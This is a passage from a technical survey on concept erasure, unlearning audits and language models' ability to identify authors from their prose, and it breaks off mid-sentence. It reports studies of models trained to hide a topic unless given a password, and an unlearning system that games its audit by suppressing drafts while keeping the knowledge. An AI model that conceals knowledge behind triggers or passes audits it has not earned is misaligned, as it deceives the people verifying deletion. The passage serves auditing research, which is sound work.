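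$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_i-\mathbf{1}[Z=i])\,X\big]=p_i\big(\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]\big)=0 .$$

The means must therefore be equal.

### The smallest edit that satisfies it

Many edits would equalise the means, including one that replaces every vector with zeros. LEACE makes the smallest change, measured by the average squared distance between the original and edited vectors. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the directions that correlate with the author, and reverses the rescaling. For two authors whose means differ by $\delta$, with overall mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this simplifies to

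$$r(x)=x-\delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

Substituting either author's mean for $x$ gives $\mu$.

As an invented example, suppose two style features each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and two authors' averages differ only on the first. One simple edit would set the first feature to its overall average in every text, which gives a mean squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second feature. This prediction has the same average for both authors, and the mean squared change is only 0.75.

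### What the edit did in experiments

Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the vectors that BERT, an early language model, computes for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting that classifier to the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158, so a linear classifier could still perform differently for men and women.

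They also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several larger models. They fitted the edits from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. The table shows the models' prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier method that also equalises the means but makes larger changes. The random control removes the same number of dimensions without regard to parts of speech.

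| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random control | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

LEACE and SAL satisfy the same theorem but cause very different amounts of damage, so the theorem can't be used to predict how an edited model will write. After LEACE erased part-of-speech information, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would. Its prose would probably fail any test for a particular novelist's style, but because the model was damaged in general, not because the style was successfully erased. Part of speech is a much broader target than one author's style, and Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on narrower concepts that also measure behaviour.

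### Two authors with the same average

A style feature can distinguish two authors even when its mean is the same for both. In an invented example, author A always scores 0 on one feature, while author B scores −1 in half of their texts and +1 in the other half. Both average 0, so the theorem's condition holds, and a distance between average profiles, such as Burrows's Delta, is zero on this feature. But the absolute value of the score separates the authors perfectly, because it is always 0 for A and 1 for B.

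Even a simple threshold beats guessing. An auditor who attributes every text above 0.5 to B and the rest to A is right about all of A's texts and half of B's, or 75% of the total if both authors wrote equally many. This is consistent with the theorem, even though a threshold on one feature is a linear rule, because the theorem covers convex losses and a count of errors is not convex.

Suppose the predictor estimates the probability that B wrote a text as $0.5+0.5x$. Attributing a text to B when this estimate exceeds 0.75 is equivalent to using the threshold, and is right 75% of the time. But the predictor gives B's texts at −1 a probability of 0, so its mean squared error is 0.375, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Training a probe on squared error or cross-entropy would therefore produce the constant answer, and the auditor would never find the useful threshold.

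Ranking measures can also reveal a difference when the means are equal. If B scored +1 in three-quarters of texts and −3 in the rest, B's average would still be 0, but a random text by B would outscore a random text by A 75% of the time.

### Nonlinear probes

Real vectors can also contain information that linear probes miss. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) point out that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear erasure. They tested stronger erasure methods on tweets, half labelled as African-American English and half as Standard American English. These labels describe a group's style rather than an author's, but they are closer to stylometry than gender labels are. Before erasure, a small neural network identified the dialect from the vectors 88.0% of the time.

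Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, is designed to match the two groups' entire distributions, not only their means. It lowered the network's accuracy to 57.2%, but accuracy at judging the tweets' sentiment also fell, from 75.8% to 70.2%. An earlier nonlinear method, KRaM, did better on both measures, lowering the network's accuracy to 53.7% and sentiment accuracy only to 73.9%.

A probe that scores near chance may simply be too weak to detect the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried several nonlinear probes and reported results for the most accurate. On vectors from a fine-tuned BERT, the best earlier erasure method still let probes predict dialect or gender at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Some earlier methods map the vectors into a larger space and erase the concept linearly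 there, which stops linear probes in that space but not nonlinear ones. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, instead minimises a general measure of statistical dependence, and brought their probes close to chance.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduced how much other information is lost when a concept is erased. Its edited BERT vectors gave about 56% accuracy in predicting gender, close to chance, but still gave 74% in predicting profession, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator. On vectors from a Llama model, the result the paper highlights left gender accuracy at about 63%. The paper proves that erasure is complete if the edited vectors are exactly independent of the concept and the original vectors can be perfectly reconstructed from the edited vectors and the concept. Training on a finite sample guarantees neither condition.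 The proof also assumes that everything else in the text is independent of the concept. When the concept is authorship, this assumption fails for authors who favor certain topics, such as a novelist who mostly writes about the sea.

### When style and subject go together

A link between author and subject also limits what linear erasure can achieve. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a concept is associated with another label, any edit that equalises the concept's means both overall and within each group of that label must also remove the linear signal for the label.

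Suppose that sea stories make up 80% of author A's texts and 20% of author B's, and that sea stories score one point higher than other texts on some feature, regardless of author. If the two authors' overall averages are equal after erasure, A must average 0.6 points lower than B within each genre. An auditor will miss this difference by pooling all the texts but find it by comparing only sea stories, as stylometrists recommend.

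He and colleagues applied LEACE to vectors from four vision models and tested 85 pairs of facial attributes. Information about the erased attribute persisted within groups in all four models. The same effect may explain why the gender gap in the BERT experiment rose again after refitting, because that gap compares men and women within the same profession. He and colleagues also offer a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each group but lets the overall means differ.

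### Erasing a concept from the weights

Like ActErase, LEACE edits activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that edits the weights. It works on the MLP layers, which store much of a language model's factual knowledge. Each of these layers outputs a weighted sum of vectors stored in its weights. A sparse autoencoder splits each stored vector into features, and the researchers look for features that promote words about the target concept, such as Harry Potter. They set those features to negative values in the vectors that express them strongly, rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

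The researchers erased eleven concepts from two models and asked 50 open questions about each concept. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. "Related" means questions on similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter. "Retrained" means questions about the target concept after brief training on related text with the answers removed.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: target / related / retrained | Llama 3.1 8B: target / related / retrained |
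|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 / 84.1 / 51.5 | 7.7 / 87.6 / 65.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 77.2 / 79.4 | 8.3 / 86.7 / 93.2 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 53.9 / 85.4 | 21.2 / 71.1 / 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 38.0 / 52.1 | 24.5 / 58.7 / 100.8 |

PISCES suppressed answers little or no better than the best rival method. Its main benefit was that less of the knowledge returned after retraining, although half to two-thirds of the original accuracy still came back. On Gemma, the fact-editing method MEMIT resisted retraining equally well but destroyed most of the model's knowledge of related subjects. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retested PISCES on eight concepts and measured accuracies of 6.5% on Gemma and 5.3% on Llama, compared with 2.5% and 5.5% for another method, CRISP.

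PISCES would probably miss most of an author's style. It finds its targets through distinctive vocabulary, so for a novelist it would select features that promote characters' names and invented words. Long sentences or a preference for "upon" over "on" don't involve distinctive vocabulary. In the PISCES experiments, erasure also worked less well when the autoencoder had no clear feature for the concept, and it may have none for one author's prose rhythm.

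### Auditing with a different kind of reader

As He and colleagues point out, a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE must score at chance, whatever else the vectors contain, so an auditor learns nothing by repeating that test. The auditor needs new texts and should train a new probe on the edited vectors. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows why a new probe is needed, using a method that shrinks some directions without deleting them. The edit can make an old probe misclassify the vectors, but a new probe can learn weights that compensate for the shrinking.

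The auditor should also try nonlinear probes and repeat the test at later layers. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE reduced a linear probe's $R^2$ for the spatial extent of objects from 0.903 to about zero. One attention step later, the property was nearly as easy to predict as it was without the edit. The researchers had fitted LEACE to the average over each input's tokens, which left the individual tokens unconstrained.

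An authorship probe can succeed even if the model retains no information about the author, because the passage itself contains the style. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its authorship probes with classifiers that use only short sequences of letters or words. An auditor would also need the same probe's score on the retrained reference model.

LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover Delta applied to what the model writes. The layers after the edit are nonlinear, so equal mean activations don't imply equal word frequencies in the output, and a production test may still find the style. If Delta finds nothing, the auditor should also compare how much the feature scores vary from text to text, which would expose author B in the invented example. A nonlinear probe may still find more information about the author in the edited model's activations than in the reference's. In that case the model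 still holds that information, but the probe can't show whether the model can use it when it writes.

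## Telling from its outputs that a model has undergone unlearning

An auditor can also use authorship attribution to try to tell whether a model wrote a given answer before or after unlearning. This trace test can be almost perfectly accurate, even on questions unrelated to the erased material. But it is poor evidence about residual capability, because a model that has kept all its knowledge can still show strong traces of unlearning.

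### Language models as authors

Language models have writing habits, as human authors do. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, then fine-tuned LLM2vec, a text-embedding network, to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right on 97.1% of new answers, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 59.8% in telling apart four sizes of Qwen2.5, against 25% for guessing.

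Shuffling the words of each answer barely lowered accuracy, so a large part of the signal lies in which words a model uses, and Burrows's Delta measures this. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) took an approach closer to classical stylometry and compared models' frequencies of common words and parts of speech with those of human writers. Some model families had very consistent profiles.

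Two versions of one model should be harder to tell apart than two companies' products. Sun, Yin and colleagues found that when a single Llama model answered under different sampling settings, a classifier could identify the setting at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The randomness of generation therefore leaves little to detect. But the classifier distinguished Qwen2.5-7B from the same model after instruction training 96.8% of the time. Ordinary further training can change a model's prose very noticeably, so an auditor who detects a change still has to find out what caused it.

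### Detecting RMU and NPO

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of attribution to unlearning. They started with Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B, and used RMU or NPO to remove the hazardous knowledge that the WMDP benchmark tests. The original and unlearned versions then answered the same questions. One classifier used only the text of each answer. LLM2vec encoded the text, and a small two-layer network labelled it as original or unlearned. Another classifier used the activations of the model's final layer, just before the model turns them into scores for the next word.

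NPO was easy to detect. For Zephyr-7B, the text classifier was right 99 to 100% of the time on every type of question. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a general decline in the quality of the model's answers, including answers about unrelated subjects.

RMU is harder to detect, because its retain term keeps the model's activations close to their original values on ordinary text. On MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, the text classifier scored 54% for Zephyr-7B, 79% for Llama, 77% for Qwen and 96% for Yi. Classifiers that used activations generally scored above 90%. A reader might notice little difference in an answer from Yi. When asked which of several methods were spatial clustering algorithms, the unlearned model chose the correct option and gave a reasonable explanation, as the original had.

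Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect. But the four models also come from different families, and Llama scored 25 percentage points higher than Zephyr despite being almost the same size. To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter would have to apply unlearning to several sizes of the same model.

The text classifier also needed the right training questions. The researchers normally used equal numbers from WMDP and MMLU. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy against RMU, including for a version trained on WMDP alone. UltraChat is a collection of everyday conversations.

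| Model and training questions | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B, mixed | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP only | 95.5 | 51.8 | 55.2 |

When trained only on WMDP questions, the Llama classifier learned to recognise the odd answers that RMU produces on hazardous subjects, which didn't help it on other questions. The UltraChat column is the hardest test for the mixed classifiers because they had already trained on MMLU answers. The mixed Llama classifier's 67.6% on UltraChat is therefore a more realistic guide than its 78.9% to how it would do on a new kind of question.

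These accuracies are for single answers, but an auditor can ask many questions. If a classifier were right 79% of the time for both versions and its errors were independent, a majority vote over eleven answers would be right more than 98% of the time. Even Zephyr's 54% might be enough. Suppose the classifier flags 54% of the unlearned model's answers and 46% of the original's. An auditor who knew the second figure exactly would need about 240 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. But 54% is so close to chance that the auditor would first have to confirm that figure on a much larger sample.

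An auditor may not have the model's original version to train a classifier on, and must then use one trained on other models. Transfer between models was uneven even when the classifier used activations, though Chen and colleagues present it as strong. On Qwen, classifiers trained on three of the four models scored between 95% and 99%, but the remaining one scored 49%, about chance. On Llama, one scored nearly 100% and the others between 75% and 82%. Classifiers trained on Llama transferred poorly, which probably accounts for the 49%. An auditor using a classifier trained on other models should therefore not take a negative result as evidence that nobody has altered the model.

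### Where the trace lies in the activations

To find out what the classifiers were detecting, Chen and colleagues looked for a shift in the activations themselves. They arranged the activations as a matrix $A$, with one row per answer, subtracted the average row, and applied a singular value decomposition:

$$A-\mathbf{1}\bar a^{\top}=USV^{\top}.$$

The first column of $V$, written $v_1$, is the direction in which the activations vary most. Projecting an answer's activation $a$ onto it gives a single number,

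$$s(a)=v_1^{\top}(a-\bar a).$$

If unlearning has moved the activations a long way in that direction, the two versions will have visibly different distributions of $s$.

For Yi-34B after NPO, the distributions differed in the final layer, even on questions unrelated to the forget set. After RMU, they looked the same in the final layer but differed earlier in the model, such as in the output of a sublayer of layer 13. This fits how the methods work, since NPO acts on the model's output probabilities and RMU on the activations of a chosen earlier layer. The shift in Yi-34B appeared in several neighbouring layers, which Chen and colleagues suggest is one reason the large model was easier to detect.

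The activation classifier could still detect RMU from the final layer, where $s$ showed no shift. This can happen because $v_1$ is the direction of greatest variation, and unlearning can leave a trace in a direction with less variation. For example, activations might have a standard deviation of 10 along $v_1$, mostly because the questions differ in subject, and 0.2 along another direction. If unlearning moves every activation by 1 in that other direction, a classifier can separate the versions almost perfectly while $s$ stays the same.

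Chen and colleagues instead suggest that the final-layer trace of RMU lies on a curved surface that no single direction captures. They support this with a plot made by supervised UMAP, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a page. The original and unlearned activations form separate groups in the plot, but this is weak evidence by itself, because supervised UMAP uses the labels to arrange the points and so tends to pull the groups apart. The classifier's accuracy on new answers is much better evidence that a trace exists, and comparing that accuracy with a linear classifier's would show whether the trace is curved.

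### Identifying the forgotten example

An investigator who knows that a model has undergone unlearning may also want to know what its developer removed. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) present a test for this, Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks (FUMA), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. They report identifying forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy in a study of 258 models and four unlearning methods.

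Each test uses a Llama-2-7B model that has usually unlearned a single question and its answer. Some questions are about the invented authors in TOFU, and others are about real public figures. The attacker gets a list of candidate questions without answers and must pick out the forgotten one. In the easy version, the other candidates come from the whole data set, and in the hard version, they are about the same person as the forgotten question. The table gives the percentage of models for which each attack chose correctly from five candidates.

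| Attack | Access needed | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | Text | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Loss on the question | Probabilities | 19.8 | 14.8 |
| Best loss over several sampled answers | Probabilities | 22.7 | 20.7 |
| Size of the gradient | Weights | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| Gradient ratio, adapter to other layers | Weights and separate adapter | 99.0 | 99.0 |

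The attacks without weights hardly worked. GPT-4's 22.5% is 16 correct choices for 71 models, and guessing would give about 14. The successful attack's 99% depends on how the researchers carried out the unlearning. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The attack calculates how strongly each question would change the adapter if training continued, and divides this by the same figure for the original weights. It therefore needs the adapter to be separate, and a developer could remove that separation by merging the adapter into the original weights before release.

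Deepak and colleagues suggest that the attack would also work on models whose developers had retrained all the weights, because the size of the adapter did not affect the attack's success. But all of those tests used an adapter. When the attack used only gradients from the other weights, it was correct just 32.7% of the time, which is probably closer to what an investigator could expect without an adapter.

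Deepak and colleagues tried four unlearning methods, then used one, gradient difference, for all their experiments. It combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The 99% result therefore applies to gradient difference with a separate adapter, and NPO and RMU might behave differently.

The attack is very strong under those conditions. It chose correctly 98% of the time even from 1,000 candidates. In another test, it had no short list and searched all 2,878 questions about public figures, first by person and then by question. It found the right question for 27 of 30 models.

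The proposed explanation is that unlearning makes the loss rise steeply around the forgotten example. Comparing losses between questions reveals little, because the loss on a forgotten question may be lower than on one that was always difficult, but the steepness remains. Comparing each question's loss before and after unlearning controls for difficulty but requires the original model. This raised the success rate to 49.3% in the easy version, but only to 25.3% in the hard one.

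The attack always returns a candidate, as Delta does with a closed list of authors. It assumes that unlearning has taken place and that the right question is on the list. If a novelist suspected that a developer had unlearned one of her books, applying the attack to her books alone would produce a title whether or not she was right.

### Trace and residual capability

A trace test compares the unlearned model with the original, while a test of residual capability compares it with the retrained reference model, so the results can differ completely. If unlearning makes the model identical to the reference, it has no residual capability. It may still be easy to distinguish from the original, whose outputs differ because it was trained on the forget set.

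Even the choice of random seed can leave a detectable difference. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found that a classifier could tell apart models trained on the same data that differed only in details of their training. A classifier might therefore distinguish a retrained reference model from the original even if the forget set had no influence.

A model can keep its knowledge and still show a strong trace of unlearning methods in its outputs. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) adapted these methods to train models to hide a topic, such as athletes or wars, unless the user supplied a password. The models were meant to retain the hidden knowledge. Classifiers detected them more than 95% of the time from short stories on unrelated subjects, even when the classifiers had trained only on other models and other hidden topics.

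Ashok and colleagues also made models hide a topic through instructions in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. These prompted models were much harder to detect, and with models of more than 70 billion parameters the classifiers did no better than chance. Ashok and colleagues attribute the difference to damage from training, since the trained models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more. They suggest that the classifiers of Chen and colleagues may likewise be detecting the general harm that unlearning does to a model's writing.

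The FUMA experiments contain similar evidence. Deepak and colleagues saved models at intervals during unlearning, and the gradient-ratio attack identified the target every time for all eight questions they followed. In a separate check on ten questions, models from before the 600th pass through the data often still gave the correct answer. One model answered that an invented author was born in Brussels until the 600th pass, then answered Montreal at the 700th. Another was trained to forget that an invented author wrote in the humour genre. After 900 passes its wording had changed, but it still gave the fact, answering that he "predominantly prefers to preach in the humorous genre".

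A damaged model can leave an equally strong trace even if it retains none of the erased knowledge. If negative preference optimization (NPO) makes a model produce gibberish, a classifier will immediately identify it as unlearned, and the model will also fail any test of whether it can write like the forgotten author.

After RMU, Zephyr-7B's answers to MMLU questions were nearly indistinguishable from the original model's. Yet according to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, RMU had mainly hidden the hazardous knowledge in this model. An auditor who treated the faint trace of unlearning as a sign of clean removal would have been wrong.

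*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) compares a model's internal representations before and after unlearning. It defines residual knowledge as the information about the forgotten data that both versions share. A trace of unlearning is a difference between the versions, so measuring it more precisely can't show how much information they still share. Some of the shared information might also be in a retrained reference model, so it may not all be residual capability.

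A larger trace also doesn't mean that unlearning has made more progress. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics* (2025) found that many unlearned models ended up further from the retrained reference than they were before unlearning.

### What a trace test can check

A trace test is still useful when a developer claims to have applied unlearning and somebody wants to verify it. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that developers should be able to offer such evidence, and call this property auditability. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, they calculate the average drop in log-probability between the original model $\theta_0$ and the unlearned model $\theta_u$:

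$$G(x,y)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\theta_u}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

If unlearning affected the requested data specifically, $G$ should be higher for the forget set than for the retain set. The researchers measure this separation by how often a random forget-set answer scores higher than a random retain-set answer. This test is more informative than one that detects any change, because a model that had deteriorated equally on everything would show no separation.

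On TOFU, eight of eleven unlearning methods passed and three failed, including plain gradient ascent. To fix the three that failed, Tiwary and colleagues train the unlearned model further until $G$ reaches 6 on the forget set, while keeping $G$ near zero on the retain set. A value of 6 means that tokens have become, on geometric average, about 400 times less probable. The developer has then manufactured the evidence, in the sense that they trained the model directly toward the number reported in the audit.

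Their complete system shows that this evidence implies little about removal. The original model still drafts every answer. The system calculates $G$ for each draft and, if it is too high, rejects the draft and asks the original model for another without the rejected draft's content words. Users no longer see the material that was meant to be forgotten, and the audit shows excellent separation, but the model that writes the answers has not unlearned anything. By the definitions used for erasure, this is suppression, and a developer who offered the audit as proof of deletion would be misleading the person who requested the deletion.

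A model can also carry traces of unlearning that have nothing to do with a removal request. *ForgetMark* (2026) uses unlearning to mark ownership. The developer picks questions that the model answers confidently, makes it unlearn the answers, and later checks whether a suspected copy also assigns those answers low probability. An auditor who detects this mark has correctly detected unlearning, but the developer chose the unlearned material only to mark the model.

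To check a claim that a model has unlearned a novelist's books, an auditor should compare its outputs with the original model's, both on requests related to the books and on unrelated ones. Another copy of the original, fine-tuned for about as long on harmless text, is a helpful control. If a classifier distinguishes the unlearned model from the original no better than it distinguishes the control from the original, the result doesn't support the claim that the developer applied unlearning. If the difference is much larger on requests related to the books than on unrelated ones, the developer has probably targeted her work, but this doesn't show that the model has lost its knowledge of it.

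A negative result can be more informative about capability than a positive one, if the test uses the right prompts. If the original model imitates the novelist well, and a sensitive test on many requests for such imitations finds no difference between the two versions, the unlearned model can presumably still imitate her. The same result on questions about geography would not show whether it could.

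Damage from unlearning can also distort a production test of style, as it did with the image generators. If unlearning makes a model repetitive, the repetition alone will make its imitations of the novelist less like her prose. Its imitations of authors the developer never tried to erase will get worse by about as much.

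## Testing whether a model still recognises an author's writing

A recognition test is less affected by this kind of damage, because the model reads the author's prose instead of writing any. A few years ago such a test would have worked only for very famous writers. In 2026 the strongest models began to name much less famous people from a single passage, an ability that some AI enthusiasts call "truesight".

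### Reports from individual writers

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and asked who wrote it. Claude named her, while ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander from the same passage. In her article for The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she gives the length needed as 150 words. Claude also identified her from a pupil's progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier, but it needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel. To check that the software wasn't passing on her account details, she had a friend repeat the first test on his computer and ran it again through the API, the interface for programmers. Claude named her both times.

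Users of the forum LessWrong then tried the test on themselves. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), a running bibliography, lists several of their reports. Opus 4.7 identified one prolific blogger from three short unpublished paragraphs about his family and a dance group, but not from four application essays he had written in 2003. Another user had four successes and four failures, and thought that in the successes the model had relied more on subject matter than on style. A third gave the model a whole unpublished draft, internet access and a hint that the author wrote on LessWrong, but it still failed to identify the author.

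These reports can't show how often the models succeed, because people are more likely to write about a surprising success than a failure, and most people who try the test have published a lot online.

Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, also objects that Piper is both well known and typical of her niche, so a model that assigns any text from the niche to its best-known writer will be right whenever the writer is Piper. Piper herself found some evidence for this when she tested messages by a friend who had published little, and Claude wrongly guessed Piper and another member of the same chat group. An experimenter could measure the effect by counting how often Claude names Piper for passages by writers who resemble her. Mills also tried the full text of a published post, which accidentally included the blog's title, and Claude could not name the author.

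### A test on 18,677 texts

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one text at a time, asked who wrote it, and counted failures as well as successes. The models had no web search or pool of candidates, unlike those in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, so any knowledge of the author had to come from their weights. Every text was either private or newer than the models' training data. The largest set consisted of 15,136 confidential reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Only one of the researchers, who had helped to run the conference, handled the reviews. The table shows how often four of the models named the right person, as a percentage of texts.

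| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 |
| Language-processing papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
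| Published reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 |

For the papers, an answer counted as correct if it named any co-author. A detector labelled about half of the published reviews as AI-written, and with those reviews excluded, Fable 5.2 scored 39.3%.

Success depended heavily on how much the author had published. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 3 of the 71 by writers with no profile there. On Reddit, it correctly attributed 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over a year, and 2% of comments by people who had not posted there. Piper's and Mills's experiences are therefore compatible.

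A model's rating of how familiar it is with an author's name also predicts whether it can identify that author's writing. Opus 5.5 named the author for 40 of 71 stories by writers it rated as familiar, and for 1 of 135 stories by other writers. An auditor could use such ratings to find authors whom the original model is likely to recognise, then test it on real passages to confirm that it does. Without that positive control, a failure after unlearning is not evidence that unlearning removed the capability, because the original model might have failed too.

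### Style and clues in the content

Some of these successes had little to do with style. Reviewers often cite their own papers, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 published reviews in which they did so, compared with 17% of the others. A paper's subject can also narrow the candidates to a few people. For each of 34 recent papers, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when they gave it the full text and asked who wrote it. The full text also reveals the authors' methods and the work they cite, so the last increase isn't purely due to style.

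Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 28% of the time from the review and 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper. But a review also shows what its writer knows and cares about, so the model may not have relied on style alone.

Desai and colleagues also had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to disguise their style while keeping the content. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on the private reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on the papers. This suggests Opus 5.5 relied on style much more for the reviews than for the papers, although rewriting can lose some content and keep some of the original style.

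The models' explanations don't settle the question. Piper found many of them absurd, such as ChatGPT's claim that her college essay was clearly by a future explainer of complex policy. Desai and colleagues checked 5,414 factual claims in the models' explanations and found 96% supported, but a true fact about a reviewer may not be the reason for the model's guess.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, express the distinction formally. Author $a$ has a distribution $C_a$ over things to write about, and a distribution $S_a(t\mid c)$ over ways of expressing a given content $c$ as text $t$. The probability that the author produces a particular text combines the two:

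$$T_a(t)=\int S_a(t\mid c)\,dC_a(c).$$

A model can recognise a novelist from her content $C_a$ alone, for example because she writes about lighthouses. An audit that tests whether her style $S_a$ has been erased therefore has to hold the content fixed.

### Recognising an author without imitating her

Unlearning that stops a model from writing like a novelist may leave it able to recognise her writing. Desai and colleagues measured how far the two abilities overlap in a model that had not undergone unlearning. They gave Opus 5.5 565 Reddit usernames and had it write two comments in each user's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment.

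For 166 of these users, Opus 5.5 had rated the name as familiar and had identified the person from genuine comments. It attributed at least one imitation to the right person for 74 of them, or 45%. It did so for none of the 149 users whose names were unfamiliar and whom it had not identified. Imitation and recognition therefore seem to draw on some of the same knowledge. But for the other 92 recognised users, the model identified the real writing and none of its own imitations, so failing a production test doesn't imply failing a recognition test.

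The experiment used the same model to write and judge the imitations, so the successful ones may contain cues that a human reader or Burrows's Delta would miss. The successful imitations may also reproduce the user's favourite subjects more than the user's style.

### Why a wrong answer proves little

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* (2025) that "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A model that answers wrongly may still have the information. It may struggle to put what it knows into words, have a reason to hide it, or need to be asked a different question.

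The results of Desai and colleagues support him, because accuracy changed greatly while the model's weights stayed the same. On one set of 500 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the right user for 22 when they asked a short question through Claude Code, a programming tool, and for 181 when they used a longer prompt through the API. Most of the difference came from refusals. On comments by users whom Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, raising its reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting lifted accuracy from 8% to 38%. On 2,000 of the ICML reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when the prompt included the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. An auditor who tried only the least favourable setup could easily mistake the lower score in any of these comparisons for forgetting.

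Training a model to chat can also hide its ability to recognise an author. Gwern noticed that when somebody asked the chat version of GPT-4 who had written one of his forum comments, it listed famous researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, most of whom write nothing like him. A version without chat training, given the same comment followed by "comment by", gave his username a probability of about 92%. Other users then got chat versions to name him by rewording the request as a sentence to complete, so the chat model could evidently identify him but tended to answer with famous names.

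In a post quoted in SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), Piper wrote that earlier models generally gave "flattering wrong answers" to her test. Those answers alone can't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to express it.

The probability a model gives an author's name can show recognition that a sampled guess would miss. The version of GPT-4 without chat training gave one commenter's name a probability of only about 6% after her own comment, so most sampled guesses would have been wrong. But that was roughly 1,100 times the probability it gave her name after Gwern's comment on the same forum post. The shared topic can't explain the difference, although the comments may have differed in argument as well as style.

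### Gwern's proposal to use sparse autoencoders

Gwern proposes to look for author knowledge in the model's activations, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a long list of features $h$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. In the notation of *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), slightly simplified,

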